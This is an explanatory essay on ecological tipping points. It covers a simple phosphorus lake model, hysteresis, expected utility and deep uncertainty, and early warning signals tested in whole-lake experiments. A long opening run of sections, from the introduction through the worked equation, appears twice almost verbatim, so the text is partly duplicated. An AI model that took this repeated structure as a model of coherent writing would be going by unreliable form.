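# Deciding under deep uncertainty about ecological tipping points, and the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing among interventions

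## Ecological thresholds, deep uncertainty and the example of a lake

An ecological tipping point is a threshold past which an ecosystem's own feedbacks carry it into a different, usually worse, condition. For example, a clear lake turns cloudy, or seaweed takes over a coral reef. Someone has to decide how much pressure from towns, farms and fishing fleets to allow on such systems before anyone knows where the threshold is, or sometimes whether there is one. Economists, ecologists and philosophers have proposed several ways to make that decision. Some weigh every outcome by its probability, while others look for plans that would work tolerably well whichever guess about the ecosystem is right. Under milder forms of the precautionary principle, which is familiar from environmental law, uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to withhold protection. Much of the argument among these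 approaches has used one example simple enough to work by hand, a lake that phosphorus can turn cloudy.

### How a lake turns cloudy

Eutrophication is the over-enrichment of water with nutrients, which makes algae bloom, depletes oxygen and kills fish. In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) name diffuse phosphorus pollution, the runoff from farm fields, towns and building sites, as its major cause in the United States. Overfertilised farm soils now hold so much phosphorus that a small fraction of it would be enough to spoil the waters downstream. Because soils change slowly, phosphorus may keep washing into a lake for years after a town stops adding it.

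A shallow lake can stay clear as phosphorus builds up, then turn cloudy when the plants on its bottom collapse. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, attributes this to the plants' effect on the water. They hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that graze on algae, from fish. This keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. As nutrients build up, floating algae and the film of growth on the leaves slowly cut off that light until the plants collapse. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and the zooplankton have nowhere to hide, so the water stays too dark for the plants to return.

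A loop like this, in which a change causes more of the same change, is a positive feedback. It gives the lake two self-sustaining conditions, called regimes: one clear and full of plants, the other cloudy and full of algae.

Ecologists often picture such a lake as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one of which represents clear water. A storm or a fish kill knocks the ball sideways. Phosphorus shrinks the clear-water valley while hardly moving the ball, so the water may look fine even as the shock needed to push the ball over the ridge gets smaller. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, call the size of the valley the lake's resilience. After a collapse, people tend to talk about the shock rather than the gradual changes that made the lake vulnerable. One of the paper's examples is Lake Apopka in Florida, which gradual changes in the surrounding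 farmland had made vulnerable before a hurricane wiped out its water plants in 1947 and probably triggered the collapse.

A threshold is the level of a pressure, or of the system's own state, beyond which a small further change produces a large response. Valuing Nature's *Demystifying Tipping Points and other forms of abrupt ecosystem change* (2020), a guide for policymakers, reserves the term "tipping point" for cases in which a positive feedback drives the change. If a lake merely responds steeply, easing the pressure brings it back along the same path, but if the feedback is strong enough to sustain a second regime, easing the pressure a little achieves almost nothing. Water clarity can drop abruptly in either kind of lake, so a manager cannot tell from the drop alone which kind it is.

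An ecological shift shows hysteresis when undoing it requires cutting the pressure well below the level that caused it. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, documents this in Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake with an average depth of 1.5 metres. Its underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only after it had fallen below 0.10. A clean-up that began in 1979 cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. The algae soon thinned out, but the water stayed murky. Ibelings and colleagues attribute this mainly to wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, keeping mud suspended in the water. The whole lake cleared in about 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream. They acknowledge that field records alone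 cannot prove cause and effect.

A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 percent, but according to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, phosphorus already stored in the sediment kept the water short of oxygen in 1981. Lake Veluwe also resisted a large cut in pollution, but the remedy that finally worked there, taking out fish, would not have removed the phosphorus from Shagawa's sediment.

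### The lake in one equation

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, worked with a model that strips all this down to a single quantity, and Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, adapted it to compare ways of deciding. Let X be the concentration of phosphorus in the lake this year. Then:

next year's X = B·X + b + L, while X is below Xcrit

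next year's X = B·X + b + L + r, once X has reached Xcrit

B is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next, b is the natural inflow, and L is the load that people add, which is the only term the town controls. Once the concentration reaches the threshold Xcrit, the sediment releases an amount r of phosphorus back into the water each year. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise built on Lempert and Collins, gives B = 0.2, b = 0.1 and r = 0.25 in arbitrary units. Suppose that Xcrit is 0.6 and that the natural inflow is the same every year.

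The lake settles where next year's X equals this year's. In the clear regime, this equilibrium is X = (b + L)/(1 − B), which is (0.1 + L)/0.8. X must be below 0.6 for the lake to be clear, so the clear regime exists only while L is below 0.38. In the cloudy regime, the sediment adds 0.25, and the lake settles at (0.35 + L)/0.8. This must be at least 0.6, which requires a load of at least 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.38, both regimes are possible, and which one the lake settles into depends on its history.

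Suppose the town permits a load of 0.37. The phosphorus concentration X settles at 0.5875, and the lake stays clear. The town then raises the permitted load to 0.40. The next year X reaches 0.6175 and the sediment begins to release phosphorus, which brings X close to 0.9375 within a few years. An 8 percent increase in the load has raised the phosphorus concentration by 60 percent. Returning the load to 0.37 lowers X only to 0.90. Cutting it to 0.20 lowers X to 0.6875, which still leaves the lake cloudy, although a lake that had never tipped would settle at 0.375 under the same load. The lake recovers only if the load falls below 0.13.

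The cut need not last, however. If the town goes straight from 0.40 to 0.10, the concentration falls from 0.9375 to 0.6375 in the first year and to 0.5775 in the second. That is below the threshold, so the sediment stops releasing phosphorus, and the town can then return to a load of 0.30 with the lake still clear. An intervention that moves the lake across the threshold can thus succeed where a moderate permanent cut fails. Fish removal works similarly. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which a drastic but temporary reduction in fish brought lasting clear water, provided the nutrient level was not too high.

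Some lakes offer no way back through the load at all. With L at zero, a cloudy lake settles at 0.35/0.8 = 0.4375. If Xcrit is 0.4375 or lower, that concentration is still at or above the threshold, the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus, and the lake stays cloudy with no pollution entering it. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish such irreversible lakes, which need some further intervention, from hysteretic lakes, which recover after a long spell of very low inputs, and from lakes that recover when inputs simply come down. The course exercise lets the threshold lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a range that includes both irreversible and hysteretic lakes:

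| Threshold Xcrit | A clear lake stays clear while the load is below | A cloudy lake recovers once the load is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | no load is low enough |
| 0.4375 | 0.25 | no load is low enough |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The lakes that tolerate the least pollution are also the ones that cannot recover from it. A town that overestimates its lake's pollution threshold therefore makes a worse mistake than one that underestimates it by the same amount.

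In the course exercise, natural inflow varies with the weather from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The lake looks equally clear at loads of 0.37 and 0.30, but at 0.37 it is only 0.0125 below a threshold of 0.6, and in more than one year in three, enough extra phosphorus flows in to tip it. At 0.30 the margin is 0.1, or two and a half standard deviations.

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, use this lake to represent a broad class of problems that includes fishery collapse and abrupt climate change. Because the sediment starts releasing phosphorus all at once, the equation produces hysteresis for any positive r, and the load that tips the lake and the load that restores it always differ by exactly r. Scheffer and colleagues use a smoother equation, dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x). Here x is the phosphorus in the water,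 a the load, b the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus (no longer the natural inflow), and f an S-shaped curve that rises around a threshold h. Two regimes can exist only if r·f′(x), the slope of the recycling term, exceeds b at its steepest. With a gentler curve, the lake clears along the same path by which it clouded, as deeper lakes may do. Anyone who uses the abrupt version has therefore already assumed that a second regime exists, which may be the point in dispute for a real lake.

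The smooth equation also has a point of no return. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, a study of early warning, uses a yearly form of the equation. For an irreversible lake, the study places the point of no return at the unstable balance between loss and recycling when the load is zero.

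## Ecological thresholds, deep uncertainty and the example of a lake

An ecological tipping point is a threshold past which an ecosystem's own feedbacks carry it into a different, usually worse, condition. For example, a clear lake turns cloudy, or seaweed takes over a coral reef. Towns, farms and fishing fleets constantly put pressure on such systems, and someone has to decide how much pressure to allow without knowing where the threshold is, or sometimes whether there is one. Economists, ecologists and philosophers have proposed several ways to make that decision. One is to weigh every outcome by its probability. Another is to look for plans that work tolerably well whichever guess about the ecosystem turns out to be right. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds in its milder forms that uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to withhold protection.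 Much of the debate over these approaches has used the example of a lake that phosphorus can turn cloudy, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How a lake turns cloudy

Eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients, usually begins on land. Algae bloom, the water loses oxygen and fish die. In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) name diffuse phosphorus pollution, the runoff from farm fields, towns and building sites, as the major cause of eutrophication in the United States. Overfertilised farm soils now hold so much phosphorus that a small fraction of it would be enough to spoil the waters downstream. Because soils change slowly, those waters may go on receiving phosphorus for years after a town stops adding it.

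A shallow lake can stay clear as phosphorus builds up, then turn cloudy when the plants on its bottom collapse. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) attributes this to the plants' effect on the water. They hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that graze on algae, from fish. This keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. As nutrients build up, floating algae and the film of growth on the leaves slowly block the light until the plants collapse. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and the zooplankton lose their shelter, so the water stays too dark for plants to return.

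A loop like this, in which a change causes more of the same change, is a positive feedback. It gives the lake two regimes, or conditions that maintain themselves, one clear and full of plants and the other cloudy and full of algae.

Ecologists often picture such a lake as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. A storm or a fish kill knocks the ball sideways. Phosphorus shrinks the clear-water valley while the ball hardly moves, so the water may look fine even as smaller and smaller shocks become enough to push the ball over the ridge. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, call the size of the valley the lake's resilience. After a collapse, people tend to talk about the shock rather than the earlier loss of resilience. One of the paper's examples is Lake Apopka in Florida, which gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made vulnerable before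 a hurricane wiped out its water plants in 1947 and probably triggered the collapse.

A threshold is the level of a pressure, or of the system's own state, beyond which a small further change produces a large response. Valuing Nature's *Demystifying Tipping Points and other forms of abrupt ecosystem change* (2020), a guide for policymakers, uses "tipping point" only for cases where a positive feedback drives the change. The difference affects how easily a lake can be restored. If the lake merely responds steeply, easing the pressure brings it back along the same path, but if the feedback is strong enough to sustain a second regime, easing the pressure a little has almost no effect. Water clarity can drop abruptly in either kind of lake, so a manager cannot tell from the drop alone which kind it is.

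An ecological shift shows hysteresis when reversing it requires cutting the pressure well below the level that caused it. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues documented this in Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake with an average depth of 1.5 metres. Its underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s, when the phosphorus concentration was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only after it had fallen below 0.10. A clean-up in 1979 cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky. Ibelings and colleagues attributed this mainly to wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, which together kept mud suspended in the water. The whole lake became clear again in about 1996, after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream. The researchers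 acknowledge that field records alone cannot prove cause and effect.

A new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80 percent in 1973, but according to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, phosphorus already stored in the sediment was still keeping the water short of oxygen in 1981. Both lakes stayed degraded after a large cut in pollution, but for different reasons. Taking out fish, which helped Lake Veluwe, would not have removed the phosphorus from Shagawa's sediment.

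### The lake in one equation

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), in *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, worked with a model that strips all this down to a single quantity, and Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, adapted it to compare ways of deciding. Let X be the concentration of phosphorus in the lake this year. Then:

next year's X = B·X + b + L, while X is below Xcrit

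next year's X = B·X + b + L + r, once X has reached Xcrit

B is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next, b is the natural inflow, and L is the load that people add, which is the only term the town controls. Once the concentration reaches the threshold Xcrit, the sediment starts to release phosphorus back into the water, adding an amount r each year. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise built on Lempert and Collins, gives the convenient values B = 0.2, b = 0.1 and r = 0.25, in arbitrary units. Suppose that Xcrit is 0.6 and that the natural inflow is the same every year.

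The lake settles where next year's X equals this year's. In the clear regime, this happens at X = (b + L)/(1 − B), which is (0.1 + L)/0.8. The lake is clear only if X is below 0.6, so the clear regime exists only when L is below 0.38. In the cloudy regime, the sediment adds 0.25, and the lake settles at X = (0.35 + L)/0.8. This must be at least 0.6, so L must be at least 0.13. When L is between 0.13 and 0.38, both regimes are possible, and which one occurs depends on the lake's history.

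If the town permits a load of 0.37, the lake settles at a phosphorus concentration X of 0.5875 and stays clear. If the town then raises the limit to 0.40, X reaches 0.6175 the next year, the sediment begins to release phosphorus, and within a few years X is close to 0.9375. An 8 percent increase in the load has raised the phosphorus concentration by 60 percent. Returning to a load of 0.37 lowers X only to 0.90. Cutting the load to 0.20 lowers X to 0.6875, and the lake is still cloudy, although a lake that had never tipped would settle at 0.375 under the same load. The lake recovers only if the load falls below 0.13.

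The cut can be temporary, however. If the town goes straight from 0.40 to 0.10, the concentration falls from 0.9375 to 0.6375 in the first year and to 0.5775 in the second. By then it is below the threshold, so the sediment stops releasing phosphorus, and the town can return to a load of 0.30 and keep the lake clear. An intervention that moves the lake back across the threshold can thus succeed where a moderate permanent cut fails. Fish removal works on a similar principle. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which drastically but temporarily reducing the fish population produced lasting clear water, provided the nutrient level was not too high.

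Some lakes offer no way back through the load at all. With L at zero, a cloudy lake settles at 0.35/0.8 = 0.4375. If Xcrit is 0.4375 or lower, that concentration is still at or above the threshold, the sediment keeps releasing phosphorus, and the lake stays cloudy with no pollution entering it. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish such irreversible lakes, which need some further intervention, from hysteretic lakes, which recover after a long spell of very low inputs, and from lakes that recover when inputs simply come down. The course exercise lets the threshold lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a range that includes both irreversible and hysteretic lakes:

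| Threshold Xcrit | A clear lake stays clear while the load is below | A cloudy lake recovers once the load is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | no load is low enough |
| 0.4375 | 0.25 | no load is low enough |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The lakes that tolerate the least pollution are also the ones that cannot recover from it.

Weather adds to the risk by changing the natural phosphorus inflow from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in the course exercise. At a load of 0.37, the lake is only 0.0125 below a threshold of 0.6, and more than one year in three brings enough extra phosphorus to tip it. At a load of 0.30, the margin is 0.1, or two and a half standard deviations, though the two lakes may look the same from the shore.

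Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, use this lake to represent a broad class of problems that includes fishery collapse and abrupt climate change. Because the sediment starts releasing phosphorus all at once, the equation produces hysteresis for any positive r, and the load that tips the lake always differs by r from the load that restores it. Scheffer and colleagues use a smoother equation, dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the load, b is now the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus rather than the natural inflow, and f is an S-shaped curve that rises around a threshold. Two regimes can exist only if r·f′(x), the slope of the recycling term, exceeds b at its steepest point. With a gentler curve, the lake clears along the same path by which it clouded, and deeper lakes may behave this way.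 Using the abrupt version therefore assumes that a second regime exists, which may be in dispute for a real lake.

### From known odds to outcomes nobody has listed

In practice the town does not know the threshold, Xcrit. Suppose it is either 0.4 or 0.6. Each possibility is a state of the world, one complete assumption about everything uncertain. The town is choosing between a load of 0.20, which keeps the lake clear in both states, and a load of 0.35, which keeps it clear only if Xcrit is 0.6. In the course exercise, each unit of load is worth 1 a year to the town and each cloudy year is a loss of 10.

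Expected utility is the average value of a policy's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In a typical year, after the lake has settled, the lower load yields 0.20 whatever the threshold. The higher load yields 0.35 if the lake stays clear and −9.65 if it does not. If p is the probability of the lower threshold, the higher load has an expected utility of 0.35 − 10p. This is 0.25 at p = 1 percent, which favours the higher load, and −0.15 at p = 5 percent, which favours the lower. The better choice changes at 1.5 percent, but a town with only a few neighbouring lakes to go by can hardly tell 1 percent from 5. Even with the right probability, the best choice for the town's only lake is, as Carpenter and colleagues stress, "a gamble, not a sure thing".

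How much this calculation can guide the town depends on what the town knows about p. Writers on the subject usually cite the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguished situations in which people can assign probabilities from those in which they cannot. Under risk, in this sense, the probabilities are known. The town would face risk if it could rely on the estimate in the course exercise, which centres the threshold on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.138.

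Under ambiguity there are several candidate distributions and no agreed way to pick one. A second adviser, for example, might consider every threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 equally likely. A load of 0.35 ruins the lake if Xcrit is 0.5625 or lower, and the chance of that is roughly 5 percent on the first estimate and 44 percent on the second. Singh and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 finding that people prefer a gain of known probability to one of unknown probability, which is one reason actual choices depart from expected utility.

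*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. All three can be unknown or disputed at the lake. The sediment's release may start abruptly or gradually, and the yearly amount may not be 0.25. A farmer and a hotel owner may never agree that a cloudy year counts as a loss of 10, and more sampling will not settle their disagreement.

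The terms overlap, since Singh and colleagues represent deep uncertainty by several probability distributions, which makes ambiguity a mild case of it. Analysts also disagree about whether deep uncertainty needs a separate category. Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* reports that many analysts think subjective probability, which expresses a person's degree of belief, is enough for both gaps in knowledge and chance events, as long as careful tests show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep uncertainty*, reply in effect that doubts about the model's structure and disagreement among experts over the probabilities cannot be treated this way, and that these are the more important kinds of uncertainty. The lake example partly supports both sides. A town councillor can always choose a value for p, and a sensitivity test will then show that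 the decision depends on whether p is above or below 1.5 percent, but the councillor still won't know which it is.

A still deeper form of uncertainty is ignorance, in which nobody has considered the outcome that matters. Carpenter and colleagues observe that economic analyses of ecosystems always omit potentially important outcomes because nobody has yet observed or can forecast them. Caribbean reefs show how this can happen. After a hurricane in 1981, sea urchins kept algae off the damaged areas and corals began to grow back. Then a pathogen killed most of the urchins. Fishing had already made plant-eating fish scarce, so algae overran the reefs. A manager who drew up scenarios just after the hurricane could easily have left out an urchin disease, and changing the weights on the other scenarios would not have corrected the omission.

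### What the policymaker has to choose

Lempert and Collins set their problem in a village beside a clear lake. The residents want development, disagree about how much the lake is worth and where its threshold lies, and know that permits are hard to revoke and buildings hard to remove. They must choose a policy, meaning a plan or rule that sets the load and may depend on later observations. If the lake is already cloudy, or close to it, they must also choose among interventions that act on different parts of the system. Cutting the load changes which regimes can exist, while removing fish pushes the lake from one regime toward the other. Scheffer notes that lowering the water level lets plants survive in murkier water, which shifts the threshold.

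If the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9 and there is no bad weather, any load below 0.14 is safe and any load of 0.62 or more ruins the lake. The villagers disagree only about the loads in between. Each increase in the load brings a guaranteed gain every year, but it also adds to the states of the world in which they lose the lake, in some of them permanently. Waiting for better measurements is of limited help, because in the course exercise observations of the threshold become precise only when the phosphorus comes within about 0.1 of it. The villagers have to set a load before they know the threshold, Xcrit, and the surest way to locate it is to let the phosphorus rise toward it.

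## How well ecological thresholds can be located or foreseen

A town can try to locate its lake's pollution threshold without crossing it, either by studying how similar ecosystems have responded to similar pressure or by monitoring the lake for signs of weakening. Ecologists have worked on both methods for decades, but neither yet produces a number that the town could safely use as a limit in a pollution permit.

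### Whether thresholds are common

The idea that an ecosystem can have more than one regime came from mathematical models, and its early proponents admitted that shifts were easier to demonstrate in models than in nature. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) reviews the field evidence gathered since. Researchers have recorded abrupt shifts between clear and murky water in shallow lakes, between dry and moist regional climates, and between states of coral reefs. Typical signs are a sudden jump in a long record, or measurements that cluster around two values with few in between. Finding a positive feedback strengthens the case for a second regime, but a weak feedback would not sustain one.

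Modelers usually assume that if insects kill half the trees in a forest, its growth will fall by about half. But *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* describes ecosystems that function much as before after heavy damage, and respond sharply only when the damage becomes more severe or lasts longer.

The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand suspected that thresholds were the exception. *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, an account from inside the research team, traces this suspicion to conversations some twenty years earlier about how gradual the responses in the group's own experiments were. In 2020 Hillebrand and colleagues published a synthesis of 36 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies, that together covered about 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems respond to fertiliser, warming, land clearance and other pressures.

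In 23 of the 36 cases, the response changed as the pressure grew. A gradual decline would look the same, so this alone is not evidence of a threshold. If many ecosystems were crossing thresholds, their responses should also spread out at higher pressures, because some would have tipped and others would not. The spread changed significantly in eight cases, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. If tipped ecosystems form a separate regime, responses should also fall into two separate clusters, but the team found no case where they did.

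This does not show that any particular lake lacks a threshold. The four lakes in the earlier table tip at loads of 0.14, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.62. A researcher who pooled them would find one cloudy lake at a load of 0.2, two at 0.3, three at 0.5 and four at 0.7. The pooled record would look like a steady decline even though every lake had jumped. The phosphorus readings would still fall into two groups, but measurement errors and differences among the lakes could easily fill the gap between the groups. Hillebrand's team ran into the same problem in simulations, where its tests found thresholds in clean artificial data but missed them once the data became noisy. Reviewers had already objected that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence of their absence, and the team made its interpretation more cautious.

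Another limitation is that the experiments rarely ran for more than some tens of generations of the organisms involved, whereas *Special feature*, an overview of papers on long-term ecological records, describes several past reorganisations of whole ecosystems. Hillebrand's side can fairly reply that if ecologists can always blame a missing threshold on too short a study, no study could count against thresholds.

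The synthesis does undermine the common assumption in environmental policy that researchers can use data to find a level of pressure below which ecosystems in general are safe. Some responses were more than fivefold even at the weakest pressures. Attempts to set such a level globally have also had little success. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* cites a proposed biodiversity limit of between 30 and 90 percent of the original number of individuals remaining, a range too wide to be much use to policymakers.

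Defenders of the threshold concept reply that managers rarely need a general threshold value. Knowing an ecosystem's feedbacks and what happened to similar ecosystems can narrow the range of likely thresholds, and ignoring this partial evidence may cause permanent damage. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Norberg and colleagues, who include Hillebrand, note that the early literature collected cases in which a threshold appeared, while syntheses measure the proportion of all relevant studies that show one. Because journals prefer clear positive results, there can be many published examples of thresholds even if that proportion is low.

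Mistakes in either direction do harm. In *Ecological Tipping Points*, Wong warns that a published threshold can make people complacent while they are below it and fatalistic once they are past it. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the synthesis, Hillebrand argues that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. Hillebrand wants scientists and policymakers to look instead at how large random fluctuations are and how long they last, which is much the same as what early warning methods measure.

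### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

An early warning method relies on a change in how the ecosystem recovers from small disturbances, so it does not require knowing where the threshold is. This change is easy to follow in the smooth lake equation, dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x).

Suppose a storm washes in a little phosphorus and raises the concentration by a small amount y above its equilibrium. The lake now loses phosphorus faster, by b·y, but the sediment also releases more, by r·f′(x)·y. The excess therefore shrinks at the rate

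α = b − r·f′(x)

At a low load, the lake is on the flat part of the S-shaped curve f, where the slope f′(x) is close to zero, so the excess disappears at almost the full rate b. As the town raises the load, the equilibrium moves up to a steeper part of the curve, where the sediment replaces more of what the lake loses, and the recovery rate α falls. At the tipping point, r·f′(x) equals b, so α is zero and the lake no longer recovers from a disturbance. Ecologists call this decline in the recovery rate critical slowing down.

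Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, an October 2026 review of early warnings that deals mainly with the climate, explain how to estimate α from a record of observations without knowing the equation. Weather disturbs a lake all the time, so there is no need to wait for a single clean shock. If the observations are a time Δ apart, the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one to the next is

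φ = e^(−αΔ)

The fraction of a disturbance that remains from one reading to the next is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it. If the recovery rate α is 1 per week, 37 percent of a disturbance remains after a week, but if α has dropped to 0.1 per week, 90 percent remains. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, and together they add up to wider swings. For random shocks of constant strength σ, the variance of the readings is σ²/(2α), so a tenfold fall in the recovery rate makes the variance ten times as large.

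Much of this warning comes late. Close to a tipping point like the one in the smooth lake equation, the recovery rate α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. By the time α has halved, the system has covered three quarters of the original distance to the tipping point.

Some shifts give no warning, including the one in the abrupt version of the lake equation. Below the threshold, a fraction B = 0.2 of any disturbance remains a year later, whether the load is 0.10 or 0.37, because the sediment releases nothing extra until the concentration reaches Xcrit. The autocorrelation therefore stays at 0.2 until the year the lake tips. A town can rely on slowing recovery as a warning only if the feedback sets in gradually, and it may not know whether it does.

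A large enough shock can also push an ecosystem into another regime even if it still recovers quickly from small ones. Du Plessis and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping. In rate-induced tipping, the pressure changes faster than the ecosystem can adjust, and the ecosystem tips even though its old regime never ceased to exist. An ecosystem can also avoid tipping after the pressure crosses a threshold, if the pressure comes back down soon enough. In these cases the outcome depends on how the pressure changes next, and a record of past fluctuations does not contain that information.

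### The Peter Lake experiments

Ecologists have tested these ideas on whole lakes. Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, were once a single hourglass-shaped lake and are now separated by an earthen dyke. Researchers experiment on Peter Lake, which covers 2.7 hectares, and leave Paul Lake untouched for comparison.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tried to shift a lake's food web slowly enough to detect any warning signs. The lake at first held many small fish that eat zooplankton, and only 39 adult largemouth bass. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 more in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young. As these grew, they began eating fish. The small fish gathered in shoals and hid near the shore, their numbers fell, and larger zooplankton took over. By mid-August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring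 one that bass already dominated.

Over three summers the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that shows how much algae the water holds, and some sensors took a reading every five minutes. Each day the team calculated the warning signs from the previous 28 days of data. In July 2009 the recovery rate in the altered lake came close to zero and the autocorrelation close to one, and the variance was high for most of that year. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Weather is unlikely to have caused the signs, because the comparison lake had the same weather and showed no sign of an outside shock.

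The warning came more than a year before the shift ended, which is a long lead time, but the bass had already started to change the lake. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions. They applied the pressure slowly, sampled often and had a second lake next door. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter doubted that such intense monitoring would be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

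The 2011 experiment did not show whether anyone could act on a warning in time. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports a 2015 experiment, led by Michael Pace, that tested this. Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, can form toxic blooms. The researchers fertilised Peter Lake a little every day, left a second lake alone and fertilised a third continuously. They had decided in advance how far the warning signs could rise before they would stop fertilising Peter Lake.

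Fertilisation of Peter Lake began on 1 June, at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, and ended on 29 June, when the warning signs crossed the limits (Batt, Eason and Garmestani 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* reports that the algae in Peter Lake soon declined to about the level in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that kept receiving nutrients. According to Pace, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

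The trial shows that a warning can come early enough to be useful when the manager can stop the nutrient inputs immediately. Few towns can do that if their phosphorus comes from farm soils. Batt and colleagues liken the bloom to a transition in which algae and the animals that graze on them begin to rise and fall in cycles. A quick recovery from that kind of shift does not imply that a lake would recover quickly from a cloudy regime maintained by its own sediment. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace advised that it would be better to cut nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

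Later work on the same kind of experiment makes monitoring look somewhat easier. Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation changed in a similar way whether they used all the frequent readings or a more widely spaced subset, so a town might manage with less frequent samples. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found warning signs in the spatial variation of conditions across an enriched lake before it bloomed, but none in a lake without added nutrients.

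### False alarms and the lakes that never tipped

Variance and autocorrelation can rise with no tipping point ahead. For example, a run of stormy years will make a lake's readings vary more. The way analysts prepare the data can have the same effect. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that filling gaps, smoothing a record or joining the output of different instruments alters the statistics used as warnings.

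To judge whether a trend might be chance, analysts generate artificial records that resemble the real one but contain no approaching threshold, then count how often these show an equally strong trend. The result depends on how they build these records, and specialists disagree about the best method. Analysts must also choose how strong a signal counts as a warning, and accepting weaker signals catches more collapses but raises more false alarms.

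A method's success rate can look much better than it is if researchers test it only on ecosystems that collapsed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 monitored lakes will tip in the next decade, and that a method flags 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the other 950:

| | Lakes that will tip | Lakes that will not |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 |

A review of the 50 lakes that tipped would find that 40 had shown a warning, a success rate of 80 percent. But only 40 of the 135 lakes with a warning are going to tip, or about 30 percent. Reading the 80 percent as the chance that a lake with a warning will tip is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The warning is still useful, because a lake without one has only about a 1 percent chance of tipping. The 30 percent figure also depends on how common tipping is. If half the lakes were going to tip, the same method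 would be right about nearly nine in ten of the lakes it flagged. The dispute over how common thresholds are therefore makes it uncertain how likely a collapse is after a warning.

The error rates of early warnings are mostly guesswork for real ecosystems. A few experiments on small lakes are not enough to estimate them, and Du Plessis and colleagues note that nobody can check a warning about a major climate shift until the shift has happened or failed to happen. Researchers therefore measure error rates largely on simulated systems, some that tip and some that do not, and the results are only as reliable as the simulations. Machine-learning classifiers trained on such simulations can warn earlier than the standard statistics, but they remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data.

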